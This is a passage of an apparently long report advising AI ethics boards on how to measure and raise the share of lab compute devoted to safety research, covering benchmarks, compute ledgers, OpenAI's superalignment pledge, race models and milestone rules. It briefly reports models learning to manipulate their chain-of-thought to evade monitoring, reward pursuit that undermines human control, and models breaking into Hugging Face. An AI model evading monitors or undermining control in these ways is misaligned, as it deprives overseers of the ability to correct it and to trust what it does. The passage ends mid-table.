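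The choice of metric alone can decide whether research looks like safety work. A well-calibrated model is right about 80 percent of the time when it is 80 percent sure. The chat models' Brier scores, which mix calibration with accuracy, had a 95.5 percent correlation with their accuracy. With a formula that isolates calibration error, the correlation was only 20.1 percent. A lab that reported only Brier scores could therefore present a more accurate model as a better calibrated one.

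Ren and colleagues give an example of a misused benchmark. BBQ, a test of social bias, includes unambiguous questions that its creators meant as a check on comprehension. Google DeepMind reported results on those questions as a safety metric, although scores on them had a 76.8 percent correlation with capability. Ren and colleagues also describe work being labeled as safety research because a safety team or a well-known safety researcher did it. An ethics board should therefore classify each project individually rather than count everything a safety team does as safety research.

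One good objection to the study is that a property can matter for safety and still improve with capability, as truthfulness does. Ren and colleagues reply that if larger models will fix a problem anyway, safety researchers should work on problems that larger models won't fix. That is reasonable advice about priorities, but it depends on a trend among 2024 models continuing in much stronger ones. They also accept that a low correlation with capability doesn't make a benchmark good. They left out fields without established benchmarks, including transparency, so the study can't settle whether interpretability is safety research.

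A more serious objection is that the correlations compare different models, while a safety project usually tries to change one. A technique could make a given model much more truthful without changing its other abilities, even if truthfulness and ability rise together across the industry. Ren and colleagues answer that researchers have often agreed to hold the model constant and then drifted from that rule. That may be true of a whole field, but a board reading one lab's results can insist on the rule much more easily.

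The percentages also depend on which models are in the sample. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran four safety benchmarks for AI agents on up to 22 models. They saw a strong tradeoff between recognizing harmless behavior and refusing to complete harmful tasks with seven models (a correlation of −0.64), but it disappeared with 18 (+0.02). With Ren's 26 chat models, a correlation of 80 percent is worth taking seriously, but one of 30 percent could easily be chance.

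Wang and colleagues also found that the R-Judge benchmark can reward a model for giving the same answer every time. R-Judge tests whether a model can tell which records of agents' behavior are unsafe. A program that always answered "unsafe" would score 0.690 on the headline metric, higher than five of the 21 models tested, even though those five could tell some safe records from unsafe ones.

Newer work supports the main finding for some kinds of safety and complicates it for others. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks, then dropped eight benchmarks that were too easy or had formatting problems. Benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behavior correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with each other. For privacy and unsafe behavior the correlation was negative, so more capable models did worse.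 The pattern held for models released before October 2024 and for later ones. BBQ's accuracy score, often the only bias result reported when a commercial model is announced, correlated more strongly with reasoning than with other tests of bias.

As the tests' designers intended, models that did well on tests of refusing harmful requests tended to do badly on tests of wrongly refusing harmless ones. Desai and colleagues did not subtract the effect of general ability, which may raise scores on many tests at once, so their study can't show how much each safety benchmark measures beyond that ability. They also point out that safety may have many parts, so weak agreement between safety tests needn't mean that the tests are bad.

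A negative correlation doesn't prove that a lab neglected safety. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) observes that GPT-5 may rate worse than GPT-2 only because GPT-2 could not have helped anyone design a weapon. A comparison with last year's model therefore proves very little, so when a team defends its project with a benchmark, the board should ask for the same model's benchmark result and general ability with and without the team's technique.

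### A ledger of 1,000 units

Once the projects are sorted, someone has to decide which categories count as safety work. Suppose a lab used 1,000 units of research compute last quarter, most of it on scaling, which here means developing and training larger models.

| Line in the ledger | Units | Narrow count | Middle count | Wide count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment and interpretability | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
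| Evaluation and monitoring | 50 | – | 50 | 50 |
| Preference training for products | 60 | – | – | 60 |
| Automated research agents | 50 | – | – | 50 |
| Scaling | 800 | – | – | – |
| **Safety share of research compute** | | **4%** | **9%** | **20%** |

The lab could defend all three answers. Its press office would prefer 20 percent, because preference training makes the product less harmful and the agents will one day do alignment research. A critic would say 4 percent, because most evaluation and monitoring is routine work that the lab must do before it can release anything. The middle count of 90 units is probably the fairest to lead with, since evaluation and monitoring reduce named risks and don't make the models more capable. But more than half of those units could be routine release work, so the lab should give the narrow figure as well. If the lab can show that its agents used 10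 of their 50 units on safety projects, the middle count rises to 100 units, or 10 percent.

The choice of total matters as much. If the lab uses another 1,000 units to serve its customers, the 90 units are 4.5 percent of all its compute. If 500 of the 800 units for scaling went to one training run, and the lab counts that run as production rather than research, the research total falls to 500 units and the same 90 units become 18 percent. Depending on how flattering these choices are, someone could report anything from 2 percent (40 of 2,000) to 40 percent (200 of 500) without inventing any numbers.

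Outsiders have trouble estimating even the total compute a developer uses. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains that this differs from the compute a developer owns, because some developers rent most of theirs. Epoch AI estimated that Google DeepMind had the equivalent of 1 million to 2.5 million H100s, a widely used AI chip, at the end of 2025. If its safety researchers used 50,000 of them, their share would be 5 percent at the low end and 2 percent at the high end. An ethics board can avoid this problem by using the lab's records, which is a good reason to insist on access to them.

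### Compute, staff or money

Compute is the best single unit for measuring how much of the research is safety work. The lab already rations it, and it is hard to do much research on large models without it. But compute is of little use without researchers, so the board also needs figures for staff.

The most widely quoted headcount comes from Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, a Bloomberg column that calls its estimate rough. According to Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, Olson found about 373 people working full-time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4 percent of more than 11,000 employees. About 200 of them were at OpenAI, and two or three were at xAI. Mentat objects that nobody has defined what counts as working on safety. The total is also a problem because it includes people who sell software or manage offices. If half of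 the 11,000 did research, the 373 would be nearly 7 percent of the research staff.

Anthropic estimated that safety work used 6 percent of its research and development compute in one week of July 2026. This can't be compared with Olson's 3.4 percent, which is a share of people at four companies. Anthropic's figure is more useful for an ethics board because it comes from the company's own records and has a stated unit, total and period. But it depends on how Anthropic sorted its projects, and it covers only one week. It is safe to conclude from both figures that safety work takes a small part of these companies' resources, probably under a tenth on any count that leaves out ordinary product training.

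Published papers are worse evidence than either. Delaney and colleagues warn that companies keep some safety research to themselves, for example because it would also help competitors make better models. Companies have even stronger commercial reasons to keep capability research secret, so a count of papers may make a company look more devoted to safety than it is.

Headcounts have become harder to interpret. After the leaders of OpenAI's Superalignment team quit in 2024, the company moved the remaining researchers into its wider research arm, Holmes reported in *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*. This may help safety researchers influence the models, but it leaves no separate team to count. Headcounts also leave out the work done by AI agents. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organization was getting 3.1 workdays of effort from AI agents for every workday of human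 labor.

Agents are also unevenly distributed among researchers. The median OpenAI researcher by agent use used more than $600 of computing a day at customer prices, and those in the top tenth used more than $7,000. A lab could keep a tenth of its researchers on safety while giving capability researchers ten times as many agents, and headcount would not reveal the difference. A board should therefore ask how much safety staff spend on agents per person, compared with everyone else.

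Measuring safety work in money lets a lab add chips, salaries and outside contracts together. It also makes small percentages look large. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, 1 percent of which is $500 million. But a company sets the internal price of its own compute, and a few very expensive hires can raise the safety budget without adding much research. Money therefore works best as a check on the other two measures.

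### The promise of 20 percent

OpenAI's pledge of compute to superalignment was ambiguous because the company announced a percentage without saying how to count it. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) states the pledge in two ways. In the opening paragraph, OpenAI introduces the new team and dedicates 20 percent of the compute secured so far "to this effort", so a reader would expect the team to get the chips. Further down, it dedicates the same share of "the compute we've secured to date" over four years to the whole problem of aligning superintelligence, and says it expects many teams to contribute. That wording would have let OpenAI count work by almost anyone.

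The pledge was for 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, but people soon overlooked that limit. The South China Morning Post left out "to date" and wrote of the compute that OpenAI "has secured over the next four years", which sounds as if the pledge also covered future chips. Jan Leike, who led the team with Ilya Sutskever, shortened the pledge further in a tweet that AIwire quoted, writing that "20% of compute is not a small amount".

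If a lab pledges a fixed amount of compute, that amount quickly becomes a smaller share of the total as the lab grows. If OpenAI's compute had grown fourfold each year from 2023, the rate that Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* gives for Anthropic's spending, and the team had received 20 percent of the original amount every year, its share of the current total would have been 20 percent in the first year, 5 percent in the second, a little over 1 percent in the third and 0.3 percent in the fourth. OpenAI could have kept its promise and still used almost none of its compute on the problem by the fourth year.

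Even the team did not know what OpenAI had promised it. Kahn's *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (2024), the Fortune report on the refused requests for chips, cites a source who said that nobody had set a clear metric. The pledge might have meant 20 percent in each of four years, 5 percent a year, or 1 or 2 percent for three years and most of it in the fourth. The team had about 25 people when OpenAI disbanded it in May 2024, ten months after the announcement.

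The team got around 1 to 2 percent, on the company's oldest hardware, according to Tech Brew's summary of the New Yorker's investigation in April 2026. Tech Brew doesn't give the total used to calculate that percentage. Still, all of Kahn's half-dozen sources had said two years earlier that the team never got close to 20 percent. Together, the two reports make it very likely that the team received a small fraction of what most readers of the pledge would have expected. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment.

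The pledge could be read as leaving most of the compute for the end, and 1 or 2 percent in the first year was compatible with that reading. If an ethics board had complained while the team existed, the company could have told it to wait. A quarterly minimum would have exposed the problem by the autumn of 2023. Any target that a board proposes later, such as a third of research compute, will also need to specify the unit, the total, whether the total grows, which projects count, and the date of the first check.

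Kahn's sources also said Sutskever was the only person on the team with enough political capital to win arguments over compute. Most of them thought access to compute got worse after his falling-out with Altman in November 2023, but one said the team had struggled to get chips from the start.

### Another 20 percent

In August 2026, during a pause in some of its training, OpenAI published a figure that is easy to confuse with the old pledge. It estimated that its new monitoring system uses compute equal to "roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored", and that this share varies a lot between workloads. Inference means running a model rather than adjusting it through training. The system covers reinforcement learning and evaluations in which models at least as capable as OpenAI's Sol use tools, and all tool use by the stronger Astra model.

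So the 20 percent figure describes the compute used to monitor certain work, not a share of OpenAI's total compute, and only a small part of it could be research. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reported that the company did not say how much of its total compute it now monitors. Other coverage was unclear about what the 20 percent was a share of. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* first gave the figure correctly but in the next sentence described it as "a fifth of an advanced computing cluster".

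In the invented ledger, if the lab monitored 200 units of inference at the same rate, the monitors would use 40 units, or 4 percent of its research compute. That would leave only 10 units in the evaluation and monitoring line for testing models and designing better monitors. Excluding the monitors' 40 units would lower the middle count from 9 percent to 5.

OpenAI deserves credit for bearing the cost of monitoring, which The Next Web reported it won't pass on to customers. But an ethics board should be wary if a lab cites its monitoring bill when asked about its safety research. A lab that ran increasingly dangerous models would spend more on monitoring, and its safety share would rise even if it hired no new safety researchers.

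### Figures to request, and how a lab could flatter them

From the records behind the draft budget, the board should ask for the following:

- **Weekly compute for each large project over the past year.** A single week can mislead badly. Between July 20 and August 6, 2026, most of the computing for OpenAI's reinforcement learning experiments with Astra-class models went to runs meant to test safety and security improvements. A snapshot from those weeks would have made the company look like a safety institute.
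- **A common measure for different chips.** If 6 percent of a lab's chips go to safety research, but those chips are a third as fast as the rest, safety research gets only about 2 percent of the computing power.
- **The narrow, middle and wide counts, all with the same total.** The total should include the largest training runs. Compute for customers should appear separately, so that the board can add it if it wants to.
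- **Every project whose label has changed since the last quarter.** The lab in the ledger could raise its middle count from 9 to 15 percent by renaming its preference training "alignment", with no change in anybody's work.
- **What safety teams asked for, what they were granted and what they used.** A lab can announce a generous allocation and then deliver the chips late, or offer them at times when nobody can use them.
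- **Safety staff in full-time equivalents, with their spending on agents.** Otherwise a lab could count every engineer who once reviewed a safety test. As a rough outside check on hiring, the board can use Epoch AI's daily archive of job postings at Anthropic and OpenAI.
- **The amount of inference the lab monitors, and the cost of monitoring it.** The lab should list this separately from research on better monitors.

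Some labs will say they don't keep records in this form. That may be true, and the first quarter's figures will probably be rough. But Anthropic produced an estimate for a week, and OpenAI knows its allocation to one class of models closely enough to report a weekly change of 59.2 percent. A lab that tracks its chips this closely can also record each project's purpose.

The board should also check some of the labels itself. It could pick 20 projects at random, weighting each by its compute, then read the original proposals and talk to the people doing the work. If the board would have labeled five of the 20 differently, about a quarter of the lab's research compute may be mislabeled. The sample is small, so the true share could be anywhere from about a tenth to a half, but even a tenth is more than the lab in the ledger devotes to safety by the middle count.

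## Deciding what balance to recommend

Suppose an ethics board finds that a lab gives 9 percent of its research compute to safety. Before asking for more, the board needs a reason to think 9 percent is too little and a way to decide how much would be enough. The principle of differential technological development provides the reason but not a way to decide the amount.

### The case for putting protection first

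The philosopher Nick Bostrom states the principle in *Existential Risks* (2002). He starts from the pessimistic premise that nobody can reliably stop a technology with large commercial potential, because there are too many independent powers and, with the worst technologies, a single breach of a ban could be fatal. But people can change how fast technologies arrive, and perhaps in what order. He argues that they should therefore try to slow dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. In biology, that would mean promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors while delaying biological weapons for as long as possible.

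In *Differential technology development*, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022) offer the principle to governments, research funders and companies. They suggest delaying or halting technologies that increase a risk and advancing safety, defensive and substitute technologies. Sandberg, one of the group, gives examples in *Differential Technology Development*. Safety technology changes the risky technology itself, as carbon capture does for a power plant. Defensive technology limits the harm without changing the source, and substitute technology provides the same benefit at less risk, as solar power does. In an AI lab, alignment research is safety technology, and a tool that patches security holes before attackers find them is defensive. A model that can do little besides design drugs might be a substitute.

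Sandbrink and colleagues name two conditions. People must be able to foresee what a technology will do, and they must be able to change when it arrives. They find that both are sometimes possible. For a lab's research agenda, the argument needs several premises:

- Somebody will probably build more capable systems sooner or later, so the order of research matters.
- The lab can tell protective research from dangerous research.
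- Protective research can get ahead of the models it guards against.
- Extra compute, staff or time will produce extra protection.
- The protection is worth what the delay costs.
- A lab that slows down won't simply hand the lead to a less careful one.

In *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (2024), the physicist Michael Nielsen doubts the first premise because he thinks Bostrom dismisses bans too quickly. A lock is worth having even though it won't stop a determined burglar, and public opposition seems to have delayed some kinds of nuclear technology for a long time. Sandberg surveyed past bans and concludes that they tend to work when a technology needs large, visible infrastructure and few people want it. Advanced AI needs that infrastructure, but many people want it. An ethics board can leave this dispute open, because if bans work better than Bostrom thought, the case for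 slowing down gets stronger.

### Telling protective research from dangerous research

Nielsen's main objection is that well-informed people often disagree about which technologies are protective. Ronald Reagan's planned missile shield looks defensive, but many analysts thought it would make an American first strike more likely, because the United States would have less to fear from retaliation. Bostrom's own paper lists superintelligence among the technologies worth having early, since it could help people defend themselves against nanotechnology. An AI company could therefore quote the paper that introduced differential technological development to argue for going faster.

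An ethics board has to judge which projects are protective, which is easier than judging whether AI as a whole is. But some safety work, such as training on human feedback, also speeds up capabilities. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, thinks this overlap is usual. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), he writes that progress on alignment and monitoring has been "very intertwined" with general progress in AI. If he is right, a bigger safety budget could lead to dangerous models sooner.

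How much this matters depends on where the extra compute comes from. Suppose a unit of compute spent on alignment advances capabilities 30 percent as much as a unit spent on capability research. If a lab moves 10 units from capability research to alignment, capability work loses the equivalent of 7 units overall, so it still slows down. If the lab takes the 10 units from serving customers instead, capability work gains the equivalent of 3. A board that worries about this side effect should therefore ask for compute from the capability budget, even though taking it from customers looks less disruptive.

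### Whether safety research has to wait for better models

Researchers can't easily study the dangers of a model that doesn't exist yet. Pachocki's example is chain-of-thought monitoring, in which staff or software read the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. The method became possible only once OpenAI had built models that reason this way. He also thinks people are unlikely to develop a satisfactory theory of how models generalize from their training any time soon, at least without help from more powerful AI.

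This is a good objection to a lab's falling years behind the frontier, but a much weaker one to studying the newest model for longer before training the next. A safety method that worked on older models can also stop working on newer ones. Pachocki reports that OpenAI can rely less and less on chain-of-thought monitoring. The models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and can do more without writing it down.

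The objection does affect when a lab should spend its safety budget. In Gan's model, early spending is generally better because what researchers learn early lowers the risk at every later stage. That may not hold if safety research quickly becomes more productive, as it could with AI agents. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Mowshowitz quotes a commenter who used to think slowing down was pointless, since a year's pause at GPT-2 would have changed nothing. After seeing how much agents speed up the best alignment researchers, the commenter now thinks six extra months could decide the outcome. An ethics board could act on both arguments by asking for more safety staff now and more time later, once agents are good enough to make that time productive.

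### More researchers or more months

A company can't quickly expand its safety research by hiring, because new staff need time to become useful, and extra compute is a poor substitute for researchers. Gan assumes that half of what a lab learns about safety requires no dedicated compute, because it comes from work such as studying models already in use, and that the other half grows with the square root of the safety compute. Doubling that compute would then raise the rate of learning by only about a fifth.

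Suppose a lab is 12 months from a dangerous level of capability and needs to finish 100 units of safety work before reaching it. Its safety teams complete 5 units a month, so only 60 will be ready in time. The lab could raise the rate to about 8.3 units a month, delay reaching that level until month 20, or combine the two, for example by completing 6.25 units a month and taking 16 months.

To raise the rate to 8.3 with compute alone, the teams would need about three times their present compute, by the formula from Greenblatt that Tadepalli cites. On Gan's assumption they would need more than five times as much, which would raise the safety share in his imagined lab from 5 to about 27 percent of all compute. If the lab could also hire two thirds more researchers, Greenblatt's formula would require only two thirds more compute. If the lab changes nothing for six months, it will have 30 units,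 and the required rate will rise from 8.3 to 11.7 a month.

Nobody can measure safety work this neatly, but a board can ask the head of research to list the tests and safeguards that the next level of capability requires, with a date for each. If the dates fall after the planned training run, the lab has the problem in the example.

### What a delay costs

When a lab slows its capability research, people wait longer for any benefits its models would bring, including new medicines. Those benefits usually still arrive, whereas a large enough disaster could prevent them permanently. But a delayed medicine comes too late for patients who die in the meantime, and a board should admit that.

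Sandberg discusses a stronger version of this objection, which goes back to Bostrom. Humanity already faces other catastrophic dangers, such as engineered pandemics, and a safe superintelligence might remove them, so each year without one carries a risk. Suppose these dangers amount to a 0.1 percent chance of catastrophe a year, and the AI would end them completely. The eight-month delay in the example would then add about 0.07 percentage points of risk, so it would be worthwhile if it cut the risk from the AI by more than that. If the other dangers came to 2 percent a year, the delay would have to cut the AI risk by more than 1.3 points. Sandberg notes that AI safety researchers still debate whether the argument is correct.

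Pachocki thinks the strongest reason to keep training much smarter models quickly is to defend against other people's AI. Models are becoming superhuman at breaking into computer systems, and defenders have little time to secure critical ones. He adds that this must not become an excuse for recklessness. Much of the defensive work he describes uses the best models already available, so a lab could do it while delaying its next training run. The argument for speed is stronger if a rival's next model will be able to defeat every defense that current models can build.

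In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) starts from the roughly $10 million at which American policymakers value a life. Avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is then worth $100,000 per person, more than a year of GDP per person. Spread over 20 years, that is about 5 percent of GDP a year. Jones points out that during the Covid-19 pandemic the United States gave up about 4 percent of GDP to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 percent. In most of the scenarios Jones models, it makes sense to spend at least 1 percent of GDP a year on reducing AI risk, even if future generations are given no weight.

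*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) gives a higher figure. A planner acting for society would give up at least 10 percent of consumption every year to avoid the risk, even if it were about 1 percent, which is at the bottom of the range of AI experts' estimates.

Both results depend on what the money can achieve. The 10 percent is what society should pay to eliminate the risk completely, which no lab can do. One percent of American GDP is roughly $300 billion a year, about six times what OpenAI has committed to spend on compute in 2026, and there are far too few safety researchers to spend it well. These estimates are a good answer to an executive who calls safety research extravagant, but a board can't use them to decide whether a lab's safety share should be 9 percent or 30 percent.

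### If a less careful rival gets there first

The most common objection to slowing down is that a competitor won't. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of a race between n teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The teams also have a level of enmity, e. When e is 0, they don't care who wins, and when e is 1, they consider a rival's win as bad as a disaster.

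Suppose no team knows its own capability or any other team's. A team that lowers its safety level, s, by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it, where e is the level of enmity. But with n teams, it would have won anyway in 1/n of cases, and in those it has added a risk of ε without any benefit. The gain and the loss balance when s = μ/(e × n). With two teams, full enmity and μ = 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. With five teams, the chance is 80 percent, or 60 percent if enmity is halved.

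Information makes the race more dangerous in this model. If the two teams learn their own capabilities, or each other's as well, the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 67 percent, because a team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, takes more risks. This is a reason for a board to hesitate before urging a lab to publish how fast its models are improving. But the model leaves out much of the purpose of publication. The teams choose their safety level once and can't make agreements, share safety findings or answer to a regulator. Real labs can do all of these things, and an agreement to slow down would need this kind of information. The recommendation drawn from the model to reduce enmity and the number of competitors is more useful, though a single lab can do only a little about either.

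A board also needs to know whether its own lab should slow down if nobody else does. Suppose the lab has one serious rival, and whichever of them is first determines the outcome:

| | Full speed | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the lab is first | 70% | 60% |
| Risk of disaster if the lab is first | 10% | 5% |
| Chance that the rival is first | 30% | 40% |
| Risk of disaster if the rival is first | 12% | 12% |
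| **Total risk of disaster** | **10.6%** | **7.8%** |

At full speed, the total risk of disaster is 0.7 × 10 plus 0.3 × 12, or 10.6 percent. With the delay, it is 0.6 × 5 plus 0.4 × 12, or 7.8 percent. So the delay makes disaster less likely even though the more dangerous rival is more likely to be first. It would increase the risk only if it raised the rival's chance of being first above 80 percent.

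The result depends heavily on how much the lab achieves with the extra time, and also on how reckless the rival is. If the delay cuts the lab's own risk only to 9 percent, the total is 10.2 percent, and the delay raises the total risk once the rival's chance passes about 53 percent. With the numbers in the table, the delay does harm only if the rival's risk is above 40 percent, four times the lab's risk at full speed. If the lab's own risk falls only to 9 percent, that threshold drops to 16 percent. A company that says it can't slow down because of its competitors should therefore also have to say what its safety teams would do with the time.

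The rival may also react. If it adopts the lab's published safety methods and its risk falls to 10 percent, the total falls to 7 percent. If it cuts corners to exploit the delay and its risk rises to 15 percent, the total is 9 percent, still lower than at full speed.

Some people object because they think a rival's victory would be terrible even if its AI worked as intended. In the table, that outcome is scored as harmless. If it is at least a third as bad as a disaster, the delay is no longer worthwhile. A government that fears an authoritarian rival and a lab that fears an accident can therefore accept every number in the table and still disagree about the delay.

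Safety research can also fail to make the race safer. In *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App*, Trager, Bova and colleagues (2022) ask whether a breakthrough in safety always leads to safer systems. GovAI, which published the tool, gives the example of every company learning how to align many AI systems with little loss of performance. The companies might then take more risks elsewhere. If a new technique halves the risk at any given speed, but a lab then speeds up enough to double it, the risk is unchanged. In *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance*, the group concludes that technical safety research may not be enough by itself.

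*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models how the price of compute changes the way competitors divide their spending between safety and performance. A summary of the work, *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, uses "safety tax" to mean the performance a company gives up when it spends on safety. A board can't assume that cheaper chips will lead to more spending on safety, because a company may spend the savings on beating its rivals.

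*Technical AI safety research plausibly increases p(doom)* argues that careful labs act on safety findings, and may turn down profitable work as a result, while reckless labs ignore them and get ahead. That is a reason to prefer safety methods that are easy to adopt, and to share them. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* argues that capability research can give a reasonable developer a larger safety budget, because a lab with very useful models can give up some of that usefulness for safety more easily than a struggling lab can. But it may not do so, and the shares of their resources that labs have so far reported devoting to safety are not encouraging.

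### What people in the industry argued in 2026

On July 28, 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that experts say no company can credibly slow down alone, and that the labs want a neutral party to check that everyone is following the same rules.

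Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the statement. According to a count that Mowshowitz quotes, the signers included 9.8 percent of Anthropic's employees, 3.3 percent of OpenAI's and 1.9 percent of Google and Google DeepMind's. Percentages this small are weak evidence of what most employees think. The names are more useful to an ethics board. Amodei, Pachocki and Chen all signed, so a board advising Anthropic or OpenAI would be writing to leaders who have publicly accepted that the world may need to buy time.

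Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* describes a dilemma in which everyone would be safer if all the labs slowed down together, but a lab that slows down alone risks defeat. This is true for a lab that mainly wants to win, but slowing down alone can be the better choice for one that mainly wants to prevent a disaster, as the table shows.

Critics attacked the statement from both sides. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about advanced AI, thought it far too mild. If experts disagreed about a bridge's safety the way they disagree about whether AI will destroy civilization, he wrote, the authorities would close it at once. Others saw any preparation for a slowdown as a step toward international tyranny, or suspected the labs of acting for profit. Mowshowitz takes a middle position that suits an ethics board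 well. Before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, he opposed forcing labs to slow down for its own sake, but he thought they were "massively underinvesting" in alignment and would benefit commercially from doing more.

In his September essay, Pachocki wrote that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". He hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common until the industry has shared safety standards, which auditors, governments or international bodies could enforce. But he also explained that OpenAI is directing its research toward AI that improves itself, because it sees no other way to stay at the frontier. That research is in some tension with his hope for slowdowns, and the board could fairly ask him how large a slowdown he has in mind and what would trigger it.

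Three days later, in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Paul Christiano (2026) explained why he was joining the OpenAI Foundation's board and put the risk of losing control of AI at 4 percent over the next year and 15 percent over the next three. He uses these numbers to communicate roughly how big he thinks the problem is, and they are not the output of a model. He reasons that once AI can do all AI research, six months might bring more algorithmic progress than the industry has made in nearly a decade, and that current training can teach models to pursue reward in ways that undermine human control. He believes an acceptable level of risk would require international coordination, but he thinks companies can still do a lot alone, including slowing development as necessary and sharing evidence about their safeguards.

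His estimates are a good reason to take the problem seriously, but a board can't put them into the table. They cover the whole industry, and they don't show how much a delay at one lab would help.

Some employees want their companies to go further. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reported that Jacob Coxon was leaving Anthropic because he thought it and OpenAI were both "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed about the danger and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 percent. He believes Anthropic is trying its best but has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence.

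Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made the opposite case in the same week. He said the United States can't pause because China won't, and that if China pulled ahead in AI, "then nothing else matters". On that view, a rival's victory is about as bad as a disaster, so almost no delay could be worthwhile. A lot of money is also at stake, since roughly 40 percent of the American stock market is tied to expectations about AI, according to Axios. Bessent's argument is strongest against a long halt by every American lab, and much weaker against moving a tenth of one lab's compute to safety, which would delay its next model by weeks.

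### A share, a margin or a milestone

The simplest recommendation is a fixed safety share. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023, published in *Science* in 2024), Bengio, Hinton and colleagues call on major technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. They describe this as comparable to spending on capabilities, but they don't derive the figure from an estimate of the risk. Eligible work includes interpretability, tests for dangerous capabilities, reducing bias, and defenses against misuse, so a lab could count more toward the third than it could under a narrower definition of safety.

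In the invented ledger of 1,000 units, the lab now uses 90 units of compute for safety and 800 for scaling. Raising safety's share to a third would take another 243 units. If they all came from scaling, scaling would lose about 30 percent of its compute. If pace follows the square root of compute, capability research would slow by about 17 percent, and a level that was 12 months away would take a little over 14. The safety teams would have 3.7 times as much compute. By Greenblatt's formula, even without new staff, they would complete about 9 units of work a month instead of 5, and would finish the required 100 units of work in 11 months. On Gan's less hopeful assumption, they would need nearly 14 months, still finishing just before the lab reached that level.

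So a third is a defensible request for a lab in that position. It is also easy to understand and check every quarter. But a lab can meet it by relabeling projects, and the figure stays the same whether the next model is harmless or very dangerous. Few safety teams could make good use of nearly four times their present compute within a single quarter.

A lab can avoid choosing a number in advance by moving compute to safety as long as the next unit does more good there than in its current use. Gan uses this rule in a model to compare taking compute from customers with taking it from capability research, measuring the reduction in risk per unit of service that customers lose. If customers could use all the compute that capability research no longer needs once the most advanced models are finished, the reduction is 0.084 when the compute comes from customers and 0.062 when it comes from capability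 research. If they could use none of it, the figure for capability research rises to 0.111, making it the better source.

The answer also depends on how a lab uses its compute now. Gan calculates from Anthropic's accounts that at least 73 percent of its compute spending goes to things other than serving paying customers. At that level, he finds, taking compute for safety from capability research does less harm than taking it from customers, even if customers could use all the compute freed. This result is useful to a board that expects to hear that customers should give up the compute. But it comes from a model with one lab and no competitors, and nobody knows the true effect of another unit of safety research. A head of research who controls the estimates could win every argument about shifting compute at the margin. The board can still use the rule to ask what the safety teams would do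 with another 10 percent and which capability projects would lose it.

Bengio and colleagues also propose that governments adopt safety policies that take effect automatically when AI reaches certain capability milestones. Strict requirements would then apply early if progress is fast and relax if it is slow. Until these policies take effect, companies should make "if-then" commitments, which specify the safety measures they will take if their models turn out to have specific dangerous abilities. Developers would also have to present a safety case, a structured argument that a system's risks are acceptable. Its claims must be ones that evidence could refute.

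Unlike a fixed share, a milestone rule corrects for bad forecasts. Suppose the dangerous level in the earlier example arrives after 9 months instead of 12. The safety teams have finished 45 of the 100 units, so the lab waits another 11 months while they finish the rest at their usual rate. If the level arrives after 24 months, the safety work is ready by month 20 and the lab doesn't have to wait. The rule also gives the head of research a selfish reason to fund safety, because slow safety work holds up the capability work.

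It has two weaknesses. Somebody has to decide whether the safety work is good enough, and a lab's own staff will be under pressure to say yes. A company can also rewrite its own rule when the rule starts to hurt its business, as Anthropic did with its pause commitments.

For most labs, the milestone rule should be the main recommendation, with outside assessors checking the safety case. It addresses the danger that capabilities will advance faster than protections, and it slows capability research only when that is happening. A minimum safety share should go with it, because otherwise a lab could neglect safety for a year and then claim, with its next model half finished, that the requirements were unrealistic. A lab that starts at 9 percent could raise the minimum by 6 points a quarter and reach a third in a year, which would give it time to hire. If the safety teams can't use the extra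 compute in some quarter, the board should keep the minimum where it is and ask for the next large training run to be delayed.

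## Writing advice that can slow capability work

A milestone rule and a minimum safety share slow a lab down only if the people who run its training can tell from the text when they have to stop. So for each restriction, the ethics board needs to state what triggers it, what the lab must do, what evidence lifts it and who decides. The board should also ask how a manager with a deadline would get around the restriction.

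### Six forms of restraint

An ethics board can recommend any of the following, and most good advice will combine several.

| Form | Trigger | What the lab does | Evidence that lifts it | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
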